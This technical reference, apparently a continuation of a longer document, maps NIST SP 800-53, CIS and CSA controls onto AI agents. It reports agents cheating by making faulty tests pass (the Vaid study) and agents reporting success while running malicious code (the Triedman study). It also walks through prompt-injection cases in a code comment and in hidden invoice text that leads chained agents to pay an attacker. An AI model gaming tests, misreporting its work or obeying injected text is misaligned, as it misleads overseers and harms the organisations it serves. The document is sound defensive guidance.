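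NIST has so far produced more groundwork than instructions. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series on 27 October. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the centre takes feedback on a rolling basis. NIST has not yet published the practice guide, which will include example systems built in its laboratories.

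The agent overlay will also need a list of attacks to start from. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments close on 18 December. NIST's 2026 method derives overlays from the taxonomy, so this draft is probably the closest thing yet to a basis for IR 8605D.

Better identity controls would largely solve the problem of the name in the log, but would do much less about the confused deputy problem. In the budget example, the assistant could use its own short-lived token, correctly tied to the employee, and still send the file to the attacker if the token allowed it to read files and send mail.

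### An illustrative AC-6 entry for the coding assistant

The entry below is an illustration written for this reference, not NIST text. It follows the format of NIST's outline for predictive AI and adds a row for the assessor.

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-6, least privilege (in the moderate baseline) |
| Stages | Deployment, maintenance |
| Assumptions to confirm | AC-3 and CM-5 already protect the code repositories, including the main branch |
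| Added requirement: identity | The assistant uses its own account and never a developer's credentials |
| Added requirement: scope | Each task gives the assistant read access to the repositories it needs and write access to one new branch. This access ends with the task, or after eight hours at most |
| Added requirement: prohibited actions | The assistant cannot approve or merge changes, edit the automated test and release settings, or read production passwords. It may prepare a release, but a person must start it |
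| Added requirement: isolation | Code and tests run in a sandbox that can connect only to sites on an approved list |
| Parameter for AC-6(7) | Review the assistant's privileges every 30 days and whenever its model, tools or standing instructions change |
| Related controls | AC-4, AU-10, CM-2, CM-3, IA-9, SC-39 |
| Attack addressed | Indirect prompt injection |
| Possible test | Plant a harmless instruction in a code comment telling the assistant to change the main branch. Then use the assistant's account to attempt the change directly. The repository must refuse it |

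The four additions here are binding, unlike NIST's discussion of AC-6, so an assessor could fail an organisation that let the assistant use a developer's account. The additions would need new determination statements, but most would be easy to check from account settings.

The model may ignore the planted comment on the day of the test, so the second half of the test attempts the change directly to check whether the repository blocks it. The time limits are judgement calls, and a team whose tasks take ten minutes should choose a limit much shorter than eight hours.

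This entry does not stop the assistant from writing bad code in its own branch. In one example from Dziemian and colleagues' paper, a coding agent asked to fix a bug follows injected text and inserts a backdoor. Under the illustrative entry, the backdoor would arrive as a pull request, and a reviewer would have to notice it. CM-3 and the organisation's code review would then matter more than AC-6. The assistant might also be able to post private code on one of the approved sites.

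### Is this just ordinary least privilege?

A security engineer could reasonably object that none of this is new. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and administrators have warned about shared passwords and excessive permissions for decades. NIST's August post describes many of the problems as the same ones that have long troubled identity management. Some incidents with agents don't involve the model's behaviour at all. Li and colleagues cite the example of CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker run code on a computer through a local agent after a single click.

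The objection is mostly right about the controls. Each change proposed above uses an existing SP 800-53 control, which is a good argument for an overlay rather than a separate catalogue for agents. An organisation that gives its agents their own accounts, short-lived tokens and narrow permissions will prevent a good deal of harm before NIST finishes IR 8605D.

But least privilege requires someone to know which access a task needs. A payroll program needs the same tables every month, while the coding assistant may discover halfway through a task that the bug is in another repository. If its permissions are too narrow, it will stop to ask for more, and frequent requests lead to careless approval. Permissions broad enough to avoid this will often be broader than the task requires. NIST adds that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials while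 pursuing its goal, so its real privileges depend partly on how well the organisation has secured everything else.

Least privilege also limits which actions an agent can take but not why it takes them, as a reader pointed out in a comment on NIST's post. This matters less for the coding assistant, which remains useful without its most dangerous powers, such as merging and deploying, so a strict AC-6 entry removes much of the risk. The office assistant, however, needs to read private mail and write to other people, and the budget theft required only those two abilities. For that assistant, an overlay that tightened AC-6 but neglected information flow under AC-4 would miss the main risk.

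## Several agents: processing an expense claim

The office assistant is hard to secure because it reads what strangers send and also acts for its user. An organisation could divide that work among several agents, so that the one that reads outside material cannot act on it. NIST's scenario for multi-agent systems divides the processing of an expense claim this way. According to Abaya, one agent extracts data from receipts and forms, another checks the claim against company policy, and a third routes approved claims for payment.

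The division helps because an attacker who hijacks the agent that reads receipts can't use it to pay anyone directly. But the agents act on one another's messages, which can contain an attacker's text.

### A receipt with hidden instructions

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for every claim over $500. Its receipt agent can open uploaded files and create claim records. Its policy agent can read those records and the policy, and can mark a claim as approved or rejected. Its payment agent can pay approved claims of up to $5,000. (These details are illustrative.)

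An employee uploads a caterer's invoice for $2,400, which came by e-mail from someone posing as the caterer. White text at the bottom states that a manager approved the expense in advance and that the caterer has a new bank account. The claim then goes through three steps:

1. The receipt agent transcribes the whole page, including the white text, and enters the approval and the bank account in the claim record.
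2. The policy agent reads the record but not the invoice. It finds a claim over $500 with a manager's approval, which the policy allows, and marks the claim as approved.
3. The payment agent confirms that the claim has been marked as approved and is below $5,000. It pays the attacker.

Each agent stayed within its permissions. The receipt agent may create records, the policy agent may approve claims and the payment agent may pay them, so an assessor who tested AC-3 and AC-6 on each agent would find nothing wrong. The company's rule about managers was still broken, because no agent checked whether a manager had approved the claim.

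Testing each agent against prompt injection might not reveal the problem either. The policy agent could well have resisted the white text if it had read the invoice itself, but it received the text as an entry in an internal record from another of the company's agents.

### Hijacking a system whose agents refuse

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often a similar attack worked. It tested five systems built on open-source frameworks: three setups of AutoGen and one each of Crew AI and MetaGPT. In most of them, an orchestrator agent assigns work to the other agents and chooses which one acts next. The systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, except Crew AI, which worked only with the two OpenAI models.

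In the main test, a user asked the system to visit a web page. The page contained a false error message, which the browsing agent passed on as if it were a real problem. The orchestrator then tried to solve the problem by calling an agent that could run code, and this agent ran the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues ran each variant ten times. The average success rate across models was between 45% and 64%, depending on the system. Older injection methods worked at most 1% of the time. (The averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than the paper's own figures for each model imply, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

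A model's own refusals may do little to protect a system. Systems built on GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked directly, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts after visiting the page.

An agent's refusal did not always stop the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote some, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added written warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the program. After describing a harmless file, one system explored the rest of the folder, found an attack file there and ran it, with no malicious page involved.

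All four models date from 2024, and Triedman and colleagues used the frameworks' default settings and tested no defences. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The attack route is more likely to still work, because it depends on how agents exchange information. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from the metadata they use to coordinate, such as error messages and progress reports. The false approval in the caterer's invoice works like metadata because it reports that a step is complete, so filters that examine only content could miss it.

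### Adapting seven controls

Most of the risks added by using several agents arise in the interactions between them. Most of the extra requirements could be written into seven existing controls. The wording in the table is illustrative, not NIST's.

| Risk | Control to adapt | Requirement to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated messages | IA-9, service identification and authentication | Every agent has its own key, signs each message and rejects unsigned ones |
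| Unauthenticated messages | SC-8, transmission confidentiality and integrity | The signature covers the content and the claim number, and stays with the message until an agent has used it |
| Trust passed along a chain | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Text from an uploaded file can fill only the merchant, date, amount, currency and category fields |
| Authority that grows through delegation | AC-5, separation of duties | No agent can both approve and pay a claim, whether directly or through another agent |
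| Authority that grows through delegation | AU-12, audit record generation | Every record carries the claim number and identifies the request that led to the action |
| Shared memory | AC-4, information flow enforcement | New entries stay out of the shared record until a separate check has accepted them |
| Runaway loops | SC-5, denial-of-service protection | The agents may exchange at most 20 messages about one claim |
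| Runaway loops | SI-17, fail-safe procedures | At the limit, the system stops work on the claim, blocks payment and alerts a person |
| Errors common to agents built on one model | AC-5, separation of duties | Two agents count as separate checks only if tests show that they rarely miss the same claims |

Five of the seven controls are in the moderate baseline. The other two, IA-9 and SI-17, are in none of the baselines. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST proposes SI-17 but not IA-9, so an agent overlay would have to add IA-9.

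If messages carry no proof of origin, the payment agent will act on anything that looks like an approval. Anyone who can write to the agents' message queue, or an unrelated agent elsewhere in the company, could then order a payment. Each message needs a signature, because one connection may stay open for thousands of claims and a single check under IA-9 at the start is too weak.

SC-8 protects information while it moves between systems. Agents often leave messages in a queue or a shared file, where someone could change them before the next agent reads them, so the signature should stay with the message. The signature should also cover the claim number, or someone could reuse an old approval for a new claim. An assessor can test both requirements by sending the payment agent an unsigned approval and one copied from another claim.

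Neither requirement would have stopped the caterer's invoice, because every message in that case was genuine. A signature proves which agent sent a message but not whether the message is true.

AC-4 would have stopped the attack. If text from an uploaded file can fill only five fields, the company has to get the approval from its own approval system and the bank account from its supplier records. The payment then fails or goes to the real caterer, even if the white text completely fools the receipt agent. Similarly, the software that runs the agents should record whether a step has finished, instead of relying on status reports that an agent has read or written.

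Fixed fields also make some of the agents unnecessary. Conventional software can confirm an approval and pay the account on file, and a company should prefer it for that step because it has no language model to hijack.

The receipt agent could still enter a false amount, which the company can catch only by comparing the receipt with another source, such as a card statement. Some claims also need free text, for example to explain a hotel night after a cancelled flight. The catalogue has no control for deciding when such an explanation from a legitimate sender is reliable, so the safest rule is to send these claims to a person.

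### Authority that grows, and work that does not stop

An agent can do more than its own permissions allow if other agents act on its requests. The policy agent cannot pay anyone directly, but it can effectively do so if the payment agent grants its requests for cash advances. Authority can also spread when an agent creates a helper. If the payment agent starts a helper to convert currencies and shares its credentials with it, the helper can also make payments.

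The Transaction Tokens that NIST pointed to in August would give the currency helper permission for only one conversion. But that specification is unfinished, and NIST has so far given organisations little advice on longer chains. Booth and colleagues asked how to handle an agent acting on behalf of someone else, but did not discuss chains of several agents.

AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties of individuals need separating, and to set access rights that keep them separate. Because the text refers to individuals, a company could separate its employees' duties and still let one agent enter, approve and pay claims. The overlay has to extend the control to agents and to what they can cause others to do. An assessor could test this by using the policy agent's account to request a payment for a claim that no other agent has entered.

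Duties are hardest to separate when an orchestrator can direct every other agent, because it then holds all their duties at once, even if the company has carefully separated their accounts. The payment step should therefore reject an orchestrator's instruction unless it comes with the policy agent's signed approval.

AU-12 covers the records that would let someone reconstruct the payment afterwards. For the caterer's invoice, three logs would show three authorised actions with no obvious link between them. The enhancement AU-12(1) calls for a system-wide trail with matched timestamps, but only the high baseline includes it. Matched timestamps would not be enough for a company that processes hundreds of claims at once, so each claim's records also need a common claim number.

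Someone still has to read the trail. Triedman and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini to classify their logs and gave up because it missed too much. A newer model would probably do better, but the company should test it on known attacks before relying on it.

Even a complete trail may not show whether the work stayed within its original purpose. A reader commenting on NIST's August post noted that an organisation can lose track of whether the agents are doing what somebody authorised at the start, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. No control expressly requires comparing the final action with the original request. This is simple for expense claims, because the employee's claim states an amount and a purpose, but it would be much harder for a request such as "sort out the travel budget".

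Loops can start without an attacker. Suppose a receipt is too faded to show a date. The policy agent returns the claim, the receipt agent rereads the same image and sends the same record back, and the policy agent returns it again. Neither agent has done anything forbidden, but they could repeat this thousands of times, running up costs and delaying other people's claims.

SC-5 requires an organisation to protect against the denial-of-service events it lists, or to limit their effects. The catalogue's discussion mentions internal causes as well as external ones, so an overlay can add loops between agents to the list. The limit of 20 messages is a guess. A company should find out how many messages its normal claims need and set the limit somewhat higher. It also needs a limit on total work, because agents that open a new claim at each turn would never reach the message limit.

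Under SI-17, an organisation lists possible failures, including the agents reaching the limit, and the procedure for each. An agent that gets no reply from the bank may try again and pay twice, so the procedure should block further payment until a person or a conventional program has checked whether the first payment went through.

Both controls depend on someone anticipating the failure. Neither requires the system to check whether the agents are still making progress. A message count is only a rough substitute for that check, because it would allow ten useless messages and might cut off a difficult but legitimate claim.

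### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. Most of them ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

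Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, and an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the explanation seems to be that agents treated acceptance as permission. When 68 single agents saw no teammate's work, only a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of them cheated. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats that it labelled as rejected.

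The models differed greatly. On gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one. The same change raised the share on gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own system.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network had one agent planted to cheat in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments because, beyond planting one cheater, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating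 neighbours. Some of the problems may have been easier to cheat on.

The same experiments tested several defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer on the same model accepts or rejects each submission | The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated |
| An honest agent warns the team in a chat, when the record has no labels | Cheating fell from 61 of 80 agents to 12 of 80, and to 2 of 80 after a second warning |
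| The same kind of warning, after the record has labelled the cheat as accepted | 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label |
| A line in the record states that an audit reversed the acceptance | Cheating fell from 96% to 68% |

Warnings worked well only if they came before acceptance and appeared in the right place. An honest agent's note in the record had almost no effect, but a message in the team chat helped.

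Nobody knows yet how far these results apply to office work. Every task was a programming problem with a planted fault, and in most of the experiments Vaid also planted the first cheat. But companies often let agents consult earlier decisions, so a similar pattern could occur. If a policy agent wrongly approves a $900 dinner, other policy agents that look up past approvals may treat it as a precedent.

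AC-4 therefore applies to shared memory. New decisions should stay out of the shared record until something other than the deciding agent has checked them. Rejected decisions should go to a store that only reviewers can read. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread, so this second rule is a sensible precaution without direct evidence.

Starting a fresh session for each claim is another precaution that takes little effort. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. The carry-over did not appear in the large networks, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem.

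Access to memory also creates a confidentiality problem. Booth and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. An employee might be allowed to see each trip on a team calendar but not a summary of what every colleague claimed in a year.

The catalogue is weakest on what to do after a bad entry has got in. Deleting the $900 precedent does not correct the claims that agents approved because of it. SI-18(5) requires an organisation to notify recipients when it corrects or deletes personal information, but it does not cover other information or require anyone to revisit a decision. An overlay would need a new requirement to find the decisions that relied on a withdrawn entry and recheck them. The AU-12 records could make this possible if they showed which entries an agent had read.

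### Three checkers and one model

A company that worries about mistakes by its policy agent might add two more policy agents and pay a claim only if all three approve it. How much this helps depends on whether the three agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose each agent misses 10% of bad claims. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same claim is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

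Suppose three agents check every expense claim, each misses 10% of bad claims, and a bad claim gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, one in 1,000 bad claims gets through on average. If all three miss the same claims, 100 get through, which is no better than using one agent.

Real agents probably fall somewhere in between, but even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 bad claims fool every agent, and each agent also misses another 50 at random. Each agent's miss rate is still 10%. All three agents will almost never miss the same random claim, but the 50 that fool every agent will get through. The combined miss rate is about 5%, or 50 times the rate for independent checkers. Adding more agents of the same kind would not catch those 50 claims.

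Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors, because they share the same training. If one copy accepts a forged invoice, the others probably will too. Their outputs vary from run to run, so a second copy will catch some errors, but mostly random ones. Attackers increase the overlap, because a fraudster who finds a forgery that gets past the model can submit it again. The bad claims a company receives will therefore tend to be the ones its agents miss.

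Using models from different developers should help but does not guarantee independence, because attacks often carried over from one model to another in CAISI's competition.

Vaid's AI reviewer, however, is evidence that a copy can be a good check in some conditions. It ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheat was visible in the code and the instructions had forbidden it, so the agents that cheated had probably recognised the problem. The reviewer also had a different job, and nobody had written the code to deceive it. A copy could similarly catch a policy agent that approves a claim clearly above the limit. It would be much less useful against a convincing forgery, where the difficulty is recognising that something is wrong.

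AC-5 is not enough, because two copies of a model can have separate accounts and duties and still share every blind spot. The closest control is SC-29, heterogeneity, which requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for the components that the organisation lists. The catalogue's discussion of SC-29 mentions protection against common failures. But SC-29 is in none of the baselines, and NIST's outline does not propose it for predictive AI. An organisation could also satisfy it by buying two different models without checking whether their errors differ.

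The company can easily measure the overlap by planting 500 bad claims and giving the second agent only those that the first misses. If the first agent misses 10%, the second will receive about 50. The second agent is a valuable check if it catches 45 of these, but it adds very little for its cost if it catches only five. The planted claims should include forgeries and hidden instructions as well as simple arithmetic errors, because the overlap may be much greater for one kind than for another.

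A check that uses different information is usually better than another review of the same receipt. The company could match the amount to a card transaction, call the caterer on a known number before changing a bank account, or have an employee examine a random sample of claims. Each check has weaknesses, but a forged PDF that fools the policy agent doesn't change the card statement.

### One volume for single and multiple agents

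NIST lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases on its project page, but plans to cover both in IR 8605D. Combining them makes sense because NIST's descriptions of the two are nearly identical, except that multiple agents work "in concert" and coordinate their actions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also uses a single definition of an agent system, which can include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them.

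Separate volumes for single agents and groups of agents would also be awkward to use. A coding assistant may work alone on one task and start five sub-agents for the next, and its owner should not have to switch overlays between tasks. Each agent in a group needs the same controls as a single agent, such as its own identity and narrow permissions, so a second volume would repeat much of the first.

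One volume is enough only if NIST treats the connections between agents as something to secure and assess. The entry format in the January outline has no field to show which agents or connections a requirement applies to. An organisation could apply an AC-6 entry to the receipt, policy and payment agents separately, pass on all three, and still pay the false caterer. NIST could mark the requirements that apply only to systems with several agents and work through the expense claim as an example. It should also include a test of the whole system, in which an assessor submits a harmless receipt with a hidden approval and checks whether a test payment goes out.

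A more serious obstacle is that NIST's method for deriving the overlays starts from a taxonomy of attacks. The November draft of that taxonomy can lead to controls on forged messages and hijacked orchestrators, but it is unlikely to lead to controls on loops, copied cheating or shared errors, because none of these needs an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA have already defined a kind of incident in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that undermine the operator's policies or controls. IR 8605D could start from such incidents as well as from attacks.

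Pillitteri and Vassilev expected the controls for AI to resemble those for any other software, and they were largely right about signatures, logs and message limits. The catalogue covers shared errors least well, because the organisation needs to know how often its checkers fail together and no existing control requires it to measure this. In January, NIST invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and such a requirement would be a strong candidate.

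## Agent controls from CIS and the Cloud Security Alliance

NIST has not released its agent overlay, but two US non-profits have published controls that organisations can apply to agents. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) kept its existing controls and explained how to use them for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) added new controls for AI to its catalogue for cloud services. NIST has mostly adapted existing controls so far, as CIS did, but it has also asked for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it could add new ones as the CSA did.

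### The CIS companion guide

The CIS Controls are 18 broad areas of security work, such as keeping an inventory of equipment. They contain 153 specific requirements, which CIS calls safeguards. A CIS Control resembles an SP 800-53 family, and a safeguard resembles a single control within that family. CIS sorts the safeguards into three Implementation Groups. The first is a minimum for organisations with little security expertise, and each later group adds safeguards to the one before.

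On 20 April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026), which applies version 8.1 of the CIS Controls to agents. It released separate guides for language models and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, helped write the guides. Sander (2026), an Astrix employee, says in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that Astrix was the principal author of the agent guide. Astrix specialises in the accounts and keys that software uses, which helps explain the guide's emphasis on identity.

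The guide covers all 18 CIS Controls. The Center for Internet Security's *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* explains that, for each one, CIS considers how the safeguards apply to an agent and where their usual assumptions fail. A software inventory, for example, needs little reinterpretation, but a safeguard that assumes a person is behind each account needs more work. Sander recommends starting with the inventory and listing models, agents, MCP connections and the credentials that link them.

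The organisation then uses its Implementation Group to decide what to do first. It must also establish who runs the agent. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* distinguishes between agents that a provider runs, agents that the organisation runs itself, and agents embedded in local software. Whoever runs the agent controls its memory, logs and connections to tools, so a customer may be unable to implement some safeguards alone.

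### From service accounts and logs to agents

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent needs a service account, an account for a program. Safeguard 5.5 in the Center for Internet Security's *CIS Controls v8.1.2* (2024) requires an organisation to list its service accounts, with an owner, a purpose and a review date for each, and to review them at least quarterly. The center's *CIS Control 5* justifies this by noting that teams often share these accounts and that some are discovered only in an audit.

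For agents, the Center for Internet Security adds identity and access controls for every tool call. The shop would list the agent's account, name the team that owns it, and check that account's permissions each time the agent tried to issue a refund. This is much stronger than a quarterly review, which can leave excessive access in place for weeks.

Another weakness of the inventory is that an account may disappear before anyone can review it. Netwrix's *When the actor disappears* describes a hypothetical company run by AI, where an account might exist for 11 seconds. Netwrix argues that Control 5 assumes that non-human accounts are few and that people review them. A real agent that creates sub-agents raises the same problem.

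Banning such accounts would be a mistake, because a stolen credential that expires in seconds is less useful to an attacker than a permanent one. The shop could instead list the service that creates the accounts, limit the permissions it can grant, and log each account it creates. The quarterly review could then cover the rules for that service, since a person can't review thousands of expired accounts.

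Audit logs need a similar change. Safeguard 8.5 requires detailed logs, including the username, the time, and the source and destination addresses, for systems that hold sensitive data. For a wrong refund, this log would show that the agent's account contacted the payment system at 10:42, but not which complaint the agent had just read or why it chose that amount.

CIS wants organisations to trace an agent's actions and make them fully auditable. To do this, the shop would need a record much like the one proposed for the office assistant under AU-10, including which tool the agent called and what amount it entered.

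If a provider runs the agent, the provider probably holds these records. Safeguard 8.12 covers collecting logs from service providers, but in the general Controls it applies only to the third Implementation Group. A small organisation in the first group would not be expected to collect the only logs that could explain its agent's behaviour. For rented agents, 8.12 should be in the first group.

Sander also describes two rules that appear in all three guides. The first is that an agent's standing instructions are configuration, so changes to them need the same approval as other configuration changes. The second is that a model's output never counts as authorisation, so conventional software must check every action on a protected resource. Under the second rule, the payment agent in the expense example could not have paid the caterer just because the policy agent had marked the claim as approved.

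### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published *AI Controls Matrix v1* in July 2025, a month before NIST announced its overlays. That version had 243 controls. The current version, described in Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), has 247 controls in 18 domains. Seventeen of the domains come from the CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already uses that catalogue can extend its existing work. The eighteenth, model security, has 13 controls on topics such as poisoning and protecting model weights.

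Much of the matrix is ordinary cloud security. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the 243 earlier control titles, including 21 on encryption and 15 on data centres. Only two titles mention agents: AIS-11, on agents' security boundaries, and IAM-19, on restricting agents' access. Several others, such as AIS-13 on sandboxing and GRC-15 on human supervision, clearly apply to agents too.

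The matrix is more useful for dividing responsibility. It defines five roles and marks which ones own or share each control. The last column of the table shows how the roles might apply to the refund agent.

| Role | Main work | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops and trains models | Trained the language model |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | Runs the servers |
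| Orchestrated service provider | Integrates and governs models on a platform | Connects the model to tools |
| Application provider | Builds products for end users | Sells the agent |
| AI customer | Uses the service and controls its own use | The shop |

SAFE-AI tells an agency to work out which parts of a control are the provider's responsibility, whereas the CSA supplies an initial allocation. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* compares this allocation to the shared responsibility model that cloud providers and their customers already use.

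Parties that share a control still need to agree clearly on who does what. To cap refunds, for example, the application provider must build the cap and the shop must set the amount. If each assumes the other has dealt with it, there will be no cap. The CSA publishes separate implementation and auditing guidelines for each role, which should make this misunderstanding less likely. A shop that built its own agent on a rented model would take on at least two roles, and perhaps three, along with their controls.

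### Self-assessment and certification

The CSA's assurance scheme, STAR for AI, launched in October 2025 and has two levels. For Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about the matrix's controls and posts its answers in a public registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The questionnaire now has 320 questions and a section for justifying the answers with evidence.

Level 2 adds an outside assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* offers four routes: ISO 27001 on information security management, ISO 42001 on AI management, both standards together, or SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls. Every route also requires the company's questionnaire to be run through Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring tool.

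A customer should find out which controls the outside assessor examined. By Bregkou's count, ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 97 and does not cover the other five, so a certificate for that standard is incomplete evidence that a company meets the matrix. For the refund agent, the customer could ask whether anyone tested AIS-11 or only read the company's answer. That question would be easier to settle for a NIST control, because SP 800-53A provides assessment procedures.

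### Measured against the OWASP agentic list

In December 2025, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP is an open-source security community best known for its list of web application flaws. More than 100 people contributed to the new list, and its expert reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. Apostol Vassilev, who helped present NIST's overlay project, endorsed the list as technically sound.

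The OWASP list describes risks and mitigations rather than controls, but it is convenient for checking a catalogue of controls. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the ten risks, and the table matches them with CIS's published advice and the closest titles in the matrix.

| OWASP risk | Closest CIS advice | Closest title in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Fixed checks before each action | AIS-15, prompt differentiation |
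| Tool misuse | List of permitted tools, human approval | AIS-11, agents' security boundaries |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Access check on every tool call | IAM-19, agent access restriction |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Protection against tools that change after approval | STA-16, bill of materials |
| Unexpected code execution | Limits on the agent's capabilities | AIS-13, AI sandboxing |
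| Memory and context poisoning | Validation of memory before use | DSP-21, data poisoning |
| Insecure communication between agents | Warning against blind trust in other agents | AIS-10, API security |
| Cascading failures | Fixed checks before each action | MDS-11, model failure |
| Exploitation of human trust | Human approval of high-impact actions | GRC-15, human supervision |
| Rogue agents | Action tracing | MDS-10, continuous monitoring |

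Titles are only a rough guide to what controls require, but judging by them, the matrix seems to offer little coverage of agent memory and collaboration between agents. DSP-21 could cover an agent's saved notes, but an assessor might reasonably read it as a control on training data. No title mentions messages between agents, so a company could secure its APIs under AIS-10 and still let one agent accept another's messages without checking them.

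CIS deals with memory and multi-agent risks more directly. It recommends that conventional software evaluate each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. This check could block a payment that lacks genuine approval. It would not stop a runaway loop, because each message could pass. The agents would still need the limits suggested under SC-5.

Exploitation of human trust is hard for both, because an agent's confident but false reason for a refund may persuade the employee who has to approve it. The employee also needs to see the order and delivery records.

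The CSA has acknowledged part of the gap. In April 2026, its new foundation announced an annex on catastrophic risk. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) describes the annex as covering failures that the matrix does not yet fully address. These include loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, according to Business Wire. The CSA planned to introduce the annex in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027, so companies deploying agents now cannot wait for the complete annex.

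The matrix's mapping to AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, shows whether AIUC-1 covers each of the matrix's controls. Bregkou reports that AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the 247 controls, partly covers 73 and does not cover 104. The mapping identifies controls that AIUC-1 lacks, such as secure model formats, but not requirements for agents that are in AIUC-1 and missing from the matrix. To find those, the CSA would need to check each AIUC-1 requirement against the matrix.

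### Tool misuse: adapt a control or write one?

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, perhaps because of an ambiguous instruction, excessive permissions or a poisoned input. Suppose the shop's manager tells the refund agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, and the agent refunds everyone, including customers whose claims it should have rejected. No attacker is involved, and the agent is using the right account and a tool the shop has approved.

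The Center for Internet Security (CIS) starts from safeguards the shop may already have. Safeguard 2.5 requires a list of permitted software, and CIS calls for a similarly strict list of tools for agents. The shop's staff would understand the idea and could use their existing processes to approve each tool. But the list doesn't help in this case, because the refund tool is on it. The shop also needs to follow CIS's advice to limit the agent's capabilities and require human approval for high-impact actions. For example, it might require approval for any refund over $200 and stop the agent after 50 refunds in a day. These numbers depend on the business, so a general catalogue can't supply them.

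The CSA's matrix has a separate control for an agent's boundaries, AIS-11, which makes a missing limit easier to notice. A shop that adapted its older safeguards could complete its software list, account inventory and logs without considering how many refunds the agent may issue. An assessor working through the matrix would at least reach a heading about the agent's boundaries.

New controls have drawbacks too. The shop's staff and auditors have less experience with AIS-11 than with access reviews, and they may disagree about what counts as a boundary. AIS-11 also overlaps with IAM-05 on least privilege and IAM-19 on agent access, so the shop must decide which control the refund limit belongs under or risk recording three different limits.

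The two approaches overlap, because most of the matrix comes from an older cloud catalogue and CIS's requirement for human approval is practically a new control for many organisations. Adapting existing controls works well for accounts and logs, where agents mainly need stricter versions of familiar practices. But limits on the amount, frequency and purpose of an agent's actions are easy to overlook when they are spread across several older controls, so NIST should give them their own control in its agent overlay.

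### Evidence of use

More companies have publicly associated themselves with the matrix than with the CIS agent guide, but the numbers are small. BriefGlance reported in *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* that on 28 January 2026 Andesite, a security company, became the third company to reach Level 2. Security Boulevard reported that by May, Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries to the registry, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2. Oracle has also announced Level 2 certification for its cloud applications.

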